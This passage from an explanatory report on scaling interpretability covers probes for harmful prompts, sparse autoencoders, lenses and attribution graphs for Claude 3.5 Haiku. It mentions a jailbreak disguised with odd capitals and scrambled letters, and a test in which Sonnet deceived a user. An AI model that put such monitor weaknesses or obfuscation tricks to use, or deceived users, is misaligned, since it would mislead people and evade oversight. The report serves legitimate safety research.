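| Rolling window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long texts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The mean token score fails in long prompts because harmless tokens far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 150 tokens, the mean is (500 − 50) / 150 = 3. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is almost −1. Learned weights reduce this dilution but do not prevent it.

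Taking the maximum has the opposite problem, because false alarms become more likely as the prompt gets longer. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score by accident, and these accidents are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. The rolling window is a compromise. A single odd token usually has less effect on an average of ten, but a harmful request normally has many suspicious tokens in a row. Unlike the mean, the window also shows which part of the text triggered the verdict, although Gemini may not have used that part in the same way.

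Training on long texts worked about as well as the rolling window but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for texts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out.

MultiMax's results varied a lot with its design. A version with 20 heads missed no attacks in long texts but raised false alarms on 82.1% of harmless long texts. Kramár and colleagues had set each probe's threshold on short texts, where this failure might not show up.

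## Cataloguing the features of large models

Each of the Gemini probes detects one thing, which the researchers had to choose in advance and collect examples of. With a catalogue of everything a model represents, they could look up a feature for cyberattacks instead, and they might find features nobody had thought to look for. The model's parameters and neurons are the obvious candidates for entries, but neither works well.

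A single parameter means little without the others. If an engineer rotated the residual stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, almost all the parameters would change, but the model's predictions would stay essentially the same. The rotation wouldn't change the neurons, but many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected 50 random neurons in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they were typically polysemantic.

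### Superposition

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of 8,192 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-70B, has room for only 8,192 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 1/√8,192 ≈ 0.011. If one feature has an activation of 10, a component that reads along another feature's direction picks up an error of about 0.11.

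These errors grow roughly with the square root of the number of active features. With 300 features active at strength 10, the total error is about 1.9, small enough to leave the signal readable. With 30,000, it would be about 19, nearly twice the signal. A model can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at once. Most feature directions then do not line up with any single neuron, so each neuron responds a little to many features.

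### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Let x be the list of numbers at one position and dᵢ the direction of feature i:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first line computes the strength of each feature, with ReLU turning negative values into zero. The second line rebuilds the activation from those strengths. Training adjusts w, b, c and d to minimize the average loss. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most of the strengths to zero.

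Suppose x = (3, 4), c is zero, λ is 1, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). These are some of the ways to rebuild x:

| Strengths of the three features | x̂ | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 2.5, 3.5, 0 | (2.5, 3.5) | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

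The last row has the lowest loss. The third feature gets a strength of 4.5 if its w is (0.6, 0.8) and its b is −0.5, since 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.5 = 4.5. The penalty makes the autoencoder describe x with one feature instead of two, but it also lowers that feature's strength from 5 to 4.5. Templeton and colleagues believe this side effect, called shrinkage, significantly harms their results.

### 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet

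Before 2024, researchers had used sparse autoencoders mainly on small models, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a commercial one. The Anthropic team trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at Sonnet's middle layer. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer numbers per position than the MLP block, so training takes less compute. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there.

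| Features in the dictionary | Share inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The researchers call the inactive features dead. The largest dictionary has eight times as many features as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones, so much of the extra computation produced no live features. However, the sample was small, so a feature for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would probably count as dead. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

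Many of the live features are easy to recognise. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the team trained the dictionary only on text. Another responds to errors in code, such as the misspelled variable "rihgt" or a division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers held the code-error feature at three times its normal maximum, Sonnet reported an error in correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, Sonnet predicted the output of faulty code as if the fault were not there. Interventions like these are better evidence than a list of matching texts, because they show that the feature affects what the model does.

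The features also differ from individual neurons. For 82% of a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, wrote descriptions of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used each description to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features.

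### Which concepts had a feature

Templeton and colleagues tested how complete the dictionaries were by looking for features that matched known concepts. They gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features on the phrase's last token. They then used Sonnet to describe what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any description specifically matched the concept.

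Sonnet can list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They then took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the dictionary's training data. Common names usually had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, a name had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than once in 12 million tokens.

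If the pattern continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. For one layer of a model as wide as Llama-3.1-70B, such a dictionary would have over 16 trillion parameters, because each feature takes 8,192 numbers to detect and another 8,192 to write. That is more than 200 times as many parameters as the whole model has. The Anthropic team thinks it probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than exist, and that finding them all with this method would take much more computation than training Sonnet did.

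Because the test counts words, it overstates the frequency of an element such as lead, whose name has other meanings. The autoencoder's training text also closely resembled Sonnet's, so when a concept had no feature, the researchers could not tell whether it was rare in Sonnet's training text or in the autoencoder's. A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of others. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

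Bigger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. The smallest has one San Francisco feature, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven. A researcher who wants to switch off everything the model represents about San Francisco therefore has to find more features in a bigger dictionary. There may be no correct number of entries for a dictionary to have.

### The GPT-4 dictionary

In June 2024, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. The researchers trained it on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. They replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. TopK avoids shrinkage. With k = 1, it would give the third feature in the example above its full strength of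 5.

Only 7% of the features in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead, which left about 15 million live ones. That is more than in Anthropic's largest dictionary, which is twice the size. The researchers started each feature with the same direction for reading and writing, and also trained dead features to predict the error left by the live ones. Without such measures, up to 90% of features died in their tests.

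A dictionary should also preserve the information the model needs to predict text. To test this, the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructed ones and ran the rest of the model. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation. An older measure scored the same dictionary at 98.2%, but it compares how much the reconstruction worsens prediction with how much setting the activations to zero does. Setting them to zero worsens prediction so severely that even poor reconstructions score well.

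Training larger dictionaries takes much more computation. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed for the autoencoder to stop improving grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. Ten times as many features would need about 4.5 times as many tokens, and about 45 times as much computation, because computation depends on the product of the two. Larger models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues trained on passages of only 64 tokens, so their dictionary may lack features that appear only deep in a long document.

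Researchers usually have a language model describe what millions of features mean. Gao and colleagues warn that these descriptions can be too broad. In earlier work, a neuron responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the description "stop" would still have scored well. They expect such mistakes to get worse as dictionaries of features grow and the features become more specific.

### More layers but smaller dictionaries

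Later projects have mostly covered more layers instead of adding features at one layer. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released dictionaries for every layer of two Google models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and for some layers of a third with 27 billion. They note that the resources needed for such a set limit research outside industry. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that the project used about 15% as much computation as training the 9-billion-parameter model, stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and produced hundreds of billions of dictionary parameters.

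*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor to Gemma Scope, covers Google's Gemma 3 models. It includes dictionaries trained at three places in every layer, but only four layers of each model have a dictionary with a million features. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the original Gemma Scope, and training over a trillion parameters in total.

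If a feature is spread over several layers, separate dictionaries can each capture only part of it. A joint dictionary avoids this, but its parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues therefore trained most of their joint dictionaries on only four layers. Researchers use joint dictionaries that cover every layer to trace connections between features, but the team made these only for the two smallest models.

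*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Two of them are mixture-of-experts models, which, like K2-Horizon 375B, use only a few of their experts for each token. Almost none of the features in the dictionaries are dead. The dictionaries for the 27-billion-parameter model have about 82,000 features at each of 64 layers. Each complete set of dictionaries, across all 64 layers, has about 54 billion parameters, twice as many as the model.

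| Dictionaries | Size of the models studied | Layers covered | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues (2024) | Undisclosed | 1 | 1 million to 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues (2024) | Undisclosed (GPT-4) | 1 | 16 million |
| McDougall and colleagues (2025) | 270 million to 27 billion | All | 16,000 to 1 million |
| *Qwen-Scope* (2026) | 1.7 billion to 35 billion | All | 32,000 to 128,000 |
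| Zhuo and colleagues (2026) | 30 billion | 3 | 1 million |

The later dictionaries in the table have at most about a million features each, far fewer than the GPT-4 dictionary or the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest model in the table with a published size has about one-eightieth as many parameters as Kimi K3.

The text used to train the dictionaries is a further difficulty. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that both Gemma Scope projects and Qwen-Scope used proprietary data. How often a concept appears in that text affects whether it gets a feature, so outsiders can't tell whether a missing feature reflects the model or the dictionary's training text. The paper's own dictionaries, for three Qwen3 models, were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages.

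The last row of the table comes from research on whether experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialise. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained dictionaries on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each of these layers has 128 experts and uses 8 for each token. Its output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, so the strength of an active feature divides exactly into one contribution per expert:

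fᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼ (wᵢ · uⱼ) + bᵢ

where uⱼ is the output of expert j and gⱼ is the weight the router gives it. The researchers averaged these contributions over 1.5 billion tokens, ignoring negative ones, and said that an expert dominates a feature if it supplies at least 20% of the total. More than half of the features at each layer had exactly one dominant expert, and 85% to 93% had one or two. GPT-5.5 then described samples of the features that each expert dominates. One expert's features mainly concern Java and Android, another's concern web pages, and another's concern geography and weather. Experts may therefore be a useful way to divide up a large model, at least at the three layers studied.

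### Massive activations distort the scores

The massive activations at the first token and at some punctuation marks also affect dictionaries. Delisle and Tan found that they cause activations to vary mostly along one direction, the first principal component. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, this direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

A dictionary can reproduce this one direction almost perfectly and get a high score even if it reproduces everything else badly. Let w be the direction's share of the variance, u₁ the unexplained share along it and u₂ the unexplained share elsewhere. Then

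total unexplained share = w · u₁ + (1 − w) · u₂

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 99.89% and u₁ is close to zero. The dictionary left 33% of the remaining 0.11% of the variance unexplained, but this added only 0.0011 × 33% ≈ 0.04% to the total unexplained variance. The standard score was therefore 99.96%.

The features that seem most important are the least reproducible. The researchers trained each dictionary several times from different random starting parameters, and ranked the features by how much removing each one worsened the model's text predictions. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

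This happens because many combinations of features can reproduce the same direction. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (8, 0). One feature along (1, 0) with a strength of 8 reproduces it exactly. So do two features along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with a strength of 5, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK doesn't penalise strength, so nothing favours the first solution if both fit within the k allowed features. Each training run may therefore produce a different combination. Removing the first of the two features leaves (4, −3), whose uncancelled sideways part disrupts the model and makes the removed feature look essential.

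The penalty in Anthropic's loss favours the single feature, since 8 is less than 5 + 5. Autoencoders with this penalty did not have the problem. Adding the penalty to TopK for GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features that recurred in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%, and changed reconstruction error by less than 1%. Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. With this change, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. Replacing a model's activations with the reconstructed ones also damaged its predictions up to 44% less.

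Even then, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred, so much of a catalogue still depends on the random starting point. The dictionaries in this study had only four features per dimension, far fewer than the largest ones above, and results may differ for larger dictionaries. The Qwen Team avoided part of the problem by excluding extremely large activations, which it found mostly at the first token.

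### Lenses

A lens describes an activation without a dictionary by turning it into a prediction of the next token. At "yard" in "The dogs in the yard", a lens might favour "is" after layer 5 and "are" after layer 9. This would suggest that information about "dogs" had arrived in between. If h is the activation, the lens computes

Q = softmax(U · norm(A h + b))

where norm is the model's final rescaling step and U contains the stored list for each token in the vocabulary. The types of lens differ in how they choose A and b:

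- The logit lens leaves h unchanged, as if the remaining layers did not exist. It needs no training but can be inaccurate, especially if earlier layers represent information differently from the last one.
- A trained lens learns A and b so that Q matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.
- The Jacobian lens uses the average effect of small changes in h on the model's final output. It doesn't require training a translation.

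A trained lens may predict the final answer before the model has computed it, because the lens learns which answers usually follow from a given activation. This helps forecast the output but is less useful for finding out what the model represents at that point. None of the three can directly describe a property that doesn't correspond to a next token.

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, say that researchers had applied trained lenses only to models of up to 20 billion parameters, though they also cite work from about the same time that reached 32 billion. The main obstacle is the size of each lens's matrix A, which has 67 million parameters in a model with 8,192 numbers per position. Placing lenses at six points in each of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers, and at two other points, takes 482 lenses with over 32 billion parameters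 in total, almost half as many as the model has.

OmniLens replaces A with the identity matrix plus the product of two narrow matrices, 8,192 × 64 and 64 × 8,192. This reduces the 482 lenses to about half a billion parameters in total. Training also takes a lot of memory because each lens has to score the whole vocabulary at every position. One version of OmniLens compares the lens with the model only on the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probabilities. On GPT-2, using 256 tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes, but the lens matched the model's final prediction somewhat less closely.

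The smaller lenses are less accurate in early layers. On GPT-2, a lens of this size chose the same top token as a full one 88.8% of the time at the last layer but only 56.7% at the first. The researchers also ran OmniLens on Llama-3.1-405B for only eight training steps, which showed that the training fits on existing hardware but did not produce a usable lens. On smaller models, they found that the places where a lens shows a behaviour most clearly are not always the best places to change it.

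### Whether a dictionary is worth its cost

Critics of sparse autoencoders argue that simpler methods extract as much information from the same activations. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, compare a dictionary to a database that has lost some of its records in compression. Their alternative stores the activations themselves, along with the text around each one. To describe a new activation, a language model does the following:

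1. It finds similar activations in the store and reads the accompanying text.
2. It guesses what they have in common, such as music.
3. It averages the matching activations to get a direction for that concept.
4. It subtracts this direction from the new activation and searches again for another concept.

The store held 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents. The researchers compared this method with Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 9B by having both describe the average activation over a passage. GPT-5 mini judged that the method covered more of the main concepts, on Wikipedia articles and on summaries of bills in the US Congress. In a separate test of changing the model's output, the method's directions scored about ten times as high as Gemma Scope's. The concepts in that test came from descriptions of Gemma Scope's features, which one might expect to favour Gemma Scope.

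At first the method did badly on the bills because its store contained few legal texts. Adding a few legal documents fixed this, whereas a dictionary with the same gap would need retraining. The comparison of descriptions is less fair to Gemma Scope, which was trained on activations at single positions, while the test used averages over whole passages. The dictionary also had no agent that could form a hypothesis, reject it and search again. A dictionary would probably still take less computation to monitor every token a model processes, since it needs only one pass through a small network, while the agent must search repeatedly.

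Templeton and colleagues had made their own comparison, which favoured dictionaries over simple directions. For several features, they subtracted Sonnet's average activation on a few examples without the concept from its average on a few examples with it. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them most, and most of the directions did not change the model's behaviour as intended. This seems to contradict Balasubramanian and Feizi, who also build directions from averages. But their agent can choose its examples from millions of stored activations, while Templeton and colleagues used the same few examples that had identified the feature. A dictionary may therefore help most when a researcher has only a few examples.

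Defenders also point out that a dictionary only has to be trained once. The Qwen Team used theirs to find out why a model sometimes inserted Chinese into English answers. A feature for Chinese text was very active in one such answer, and suppressing it removed the Chinese. The team then trained a model to keep such features inactive, which reduced the problem. Comparing activations on Chinese and English text might have revealed a similar direction without a dictionary. A dictionary should help more when nobody knows what to compare. In one test where Sonnet deceived a user, for instance, Anthropic's researchers noticed a feature for internal conflict that they say they might not have thought to look for.

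## Tracing one answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

A dictionary only lists features, while a circuit should show how some features lead to others and finally to an answer. Wang and colleagues built their circuit for the Mary-and-John prompts from attention heads in a model with 124 million parameters. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tried the same approach on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion.

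### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the MMLU exam. Each prompt contains a question and four answers labelled (A) to (D), and stops just before the letter of the right answer. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla picked the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, while the 70-billion-parameter version did so 68% of the time. The smaller model also failed when the question only asked which option matched a given word, so researchers could not have studied this ability in it. They studied how the larger model finds the letter of the right answer, but not how it knows which answer is right.

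Finding the relevant components was fairly easy. Chinchilla has 5,200 components, with 64 heads and an MLP block in each of its 80 layers. Because the final residual stream is the sum of their outputs, the researchers could measure from one run how much each component adds directly to the logit of each letter. Averaged over 128 prompts, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks made 80% of the total positive contribution. When the researchers replaced the outputs of these 45 components with their outputs on a prompt with a different question, the model mostly gave the right letter for that other question.

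Some of these heads, called correct letter heads, attend from the last position to the label of the right answer and raise its logit. A label comes before the text of its answer, and a position can draw only on earlier positions, so the label can't contain information about that text. Other heads collect information from the text of the right answer and carry it to the last position, where it shapes the correct letter heads' query.

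It was harder to find out what the query represents. The researchers compressed the queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads any less effective. In those three dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D form four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. The researchers guessed that the directions stand for "first item in a list", "second item" and so on, which would work with any labels. They tested this by changing the prompts:

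| Change to the prompt | Result with the compressed heads |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | Almost no difference |
| Random letters, such as O, E, B and P | The heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 | Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing |

The directions therefore represent partly the position in a list and partly the letters A to D themselves. This account predicted what the heads do on ordinary exam questions, but not on questions with other labels. It also left some results unexplained. For example, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that existing methods work on a large model but give noisy and sometimes contradictory results, and that analysis by hand takes a lot of work.

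### Replacing the MLP blocks with features

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that uses features instead of heads and explains one prompt at a time instead of a whole task. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features were active on the prompt and how much each contributed to other features and to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

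A sparse autoencoder is not ideal for this purpose. It rewrites the activations at one place, but an MLP block with a nonlinear function may lie between two such places, so the effect of one feature on another isn't a fixed number. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using a few active features, and can then stand in for the block. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

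a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ D(k→ℓ) · a(k), with k running from 1 to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) contains the feature strengths at that layer, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to minimise the squared error, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

The cross-layer design shortens the graphs. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if Haiku builds up the signal step by step, the graph leaves out those steps.

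The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. On average, 235 of them are active on a token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features for the smaller, 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5%. When the researchers replaced that model's MLP blocks with the transcoder, it predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. They tested this on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so that easy tokens would not inflate the score.

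A model that gives a different answer half the time can't explain the original's answers. The researchers therefore correct it separately for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. At every layer and position, they add the difference between the MLP block's real output and the transcoder's prediction. In the graph, each of these corrections is an error node. It contributes to later features but has no inputs of its own, and nobody can say what it represents.
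3. They fix the attention weights, and the factors by which layer normalisation rescales the stream, at their values from the original run.

The corrected version matches the original's output exactly on that prompt because it was built to, so the match is not evidence that the two compute the answer the same way.

With everything else fixed, one feature affects another only through addition and multiplication by constants. If aₛ is the strength of feature s and w(s→t) is the constant that connects it to feature t, then

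input to t = Σₛ aₛ · w(s→t)

and each term is one connection in the graph. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a feature which promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from a Texas feature, 2 from a feature for capitals and 0.5 from error nodes. The total is 5.5. If the feature's threshold is 4, it needs both the Texas input and the capital input, since removing either would leave at most 3.5. The sizes of the connections alone don't show this.

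### Pruning the graph

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" has about ten tokens. At 235 active features per token, that gives about 2,350 features and almost 2.8 million pairs of features. A graph of that size is too large to read, so the researchers prune it.

To decide what to keep, they take the absolute value of every connection and rescale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the table of these values, the total influence of each node on each other node is

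B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A covers direct connections, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on. They keep the nodes with the most influence on the answer. The effect of pruning on the graph for one prompt, which asked for an acronym, was as follows. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features in the graph and not from error nodes or pruned ones.

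| Approximate share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A person then reads sample texts for each feature, labels it and groups features that play the same role. The team tried to automate the grouping, but no method they tried was good enough. The simple published diagrams show these groups, so they involve more human judgement than the graphs do.

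### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas, "capital" and Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that the graph contains both the two-step route and a shortcut that does not depend on it. On the two-step route, Dallas features activate Texas features, which activate features that promote "Austin". Features for the word "capital" also contribute to "Austin" by activating features that promote the names of capitals in general.

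The graph describes the replacement, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. They fixed the labels and groups first, then pushed one group at a time to a negative multiple of its original strength:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and the features for "Austin", but hardly changed the features that promote capitals in general. The model named other state capitals.
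- Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features that promote capitals and those for "Austin", but left Texas largely unchanged.
- Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model continue with something other than a capital.

They then made a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is the strongest of the tests because it predicts one particular word. If Haiku had relied only on the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, swapping the state features would not have produced California's capital. Similar swaps with places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

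Some of the agreement between the graph and the test is automatic. The method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues say they usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect, and that they keep attention patterns fixed during these tests.

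The same method can show where in a text the model stores information. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline between the two lines. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and activated one for "green", which affected the last word only when they intervened at the newline. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

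### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The examples show that a mechanism exists in a particular case, but not how common it is.

The graph's largest gap is that it shows what information attention heads move between positions, but not why they attend to those positions. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out that a head attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Researchers had already explained this mechanism in models with only two layers.

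Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Asked when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers B. In the graph, this answer comes from features on the tokens after "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model picked out 1945. Chinchilla's correct letter heads belong to this step, so the older method explains something that the newer one omits. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three features that seem to mark a correct answer, but they only have a hypothesis about how these features direct attention.

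In principle, researchers could also explain an attention score by dividing it among pairs of features, one from each position. With 235 active features on each token, every two tokens could have up to about 55,000 pairs. Ameisen and colleagues consider this one of the most important problems to solve.

Error nodes can also hide the whole explanation. In one test, a user asked Haiku for software to steal passwords, disguising the request with odd capitals and scrambled letters, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the disguised text was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder was probably trained on little text like this, but unusual prompts are often the ones safety researchers most want to understand.

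The graph shows only active features, but a model's answer can also depend on an inactive one. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku invented a fact about an unknown person, a researcher has to find out why the features for being unable to answer were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues did this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and a made-up "Michael Batkin", so they had to know which prompts to compare.

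Feature labels can also be wrong. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve, so each feature that seemed to promote "during" must have stood for something narrower. They also mislabelled arithmetic features until they plotted each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The same check isn't possible for a feature related to refusals, because nobody can list every possible input for it.

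General tests of the graphs gave mixed results. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. But when the researchers made the same change in the corrected replacement and in the original model, the two differed more with each later layer. After one layer, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The graphs are therefore more reliable for nearby steps than for long chains of steps.

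### Longer prompts and less labour

According to Anthropic, a person needs a few hours to understand the circuit for a prompt of tens of words. If 30 words take three hours and the work grows in proportion to the length, a 3,000-word chain of reasoning would take 300 hours.

The computation also grows with input length, because a full graph needs one backward pass for each active feature. For 100,000 tokens, this would be about 23.5 million passes, or 272 days at an optimistic one second each. Ameisen and colleagues can reduce the number of passes by starting from the answer and tracing back only from the most influential nodes found so far, but a person still has to interpret the result.

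Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that makes attribution graphs for popular open models, with a website for exploring them. Neuronpedia, which hosts the website, reports that researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the work. The tools make the graphs easier to produce and check, but interpreting them still takes work.

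Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, look for connections without any intervention. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the strengths of features at two places in the model for many texts and fits a linear regression that predicts the later features from the earlier ones:

minimise ‖Z₂ − AᵀZ₁‖² + λ‖A‖₁

Z₁ and Z₂ contain the feature strengths, and A contains one number for each possible connection. As in ContextCite, the penalty sets most of these numbers to zero. The method needs one ordinary run per text and no backward passes. On a benchmark of 16 artificial cases with known circuits, and on the Mary-and-John task, it recovered circuits about as accurately as leading gradient methods and took much less time. Its advantage should be greatest on long texts, because the amount of computation in the regression doesn't depend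 on their length.

The saving has drawbacks. A connection in A may not be causal, because two features can vary together when both depend on a third. Yin and colleagues accept this and describe the result as a map of the strongest dependencies. The method also assumes that features affect each other linearly. It produces one circuit for a whole set of texts, so it can't explain why Haiku answered "Austin" on one occasion. Large dictionaries still require a lot of computing resources. With 16,000 features at each place, A has 256 million entries, and with a million features it would have a trillion. The largest model in the study has 9 billion parameters.

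### Whether size is the obstacle

Some evidence suggests that large models share mechanisms with small ones, so researchers may not need a new explanation for every new model. Ameisen and colleagues cite a study by Tigges and colleagues (2024) of Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, which found that many circuits stay consistent across training and scale. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, though, so the study doesn't show that the same holds for the largest models today.

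To calculate 36 + 59, Haiku uses one set of features for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit, then combines them to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. The 18-layer model has a similar but less clear structure.

Several of the failures don't depend on size either. The Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small stopped matching the model when the prompt included an extra sentence, and the account of Chinchilla's heads failed when the labels were unfamiliar. Attribution graphs can't explain Haiku's "Aunt Sally" completion, even though a two-layer model can complete the same prompt.

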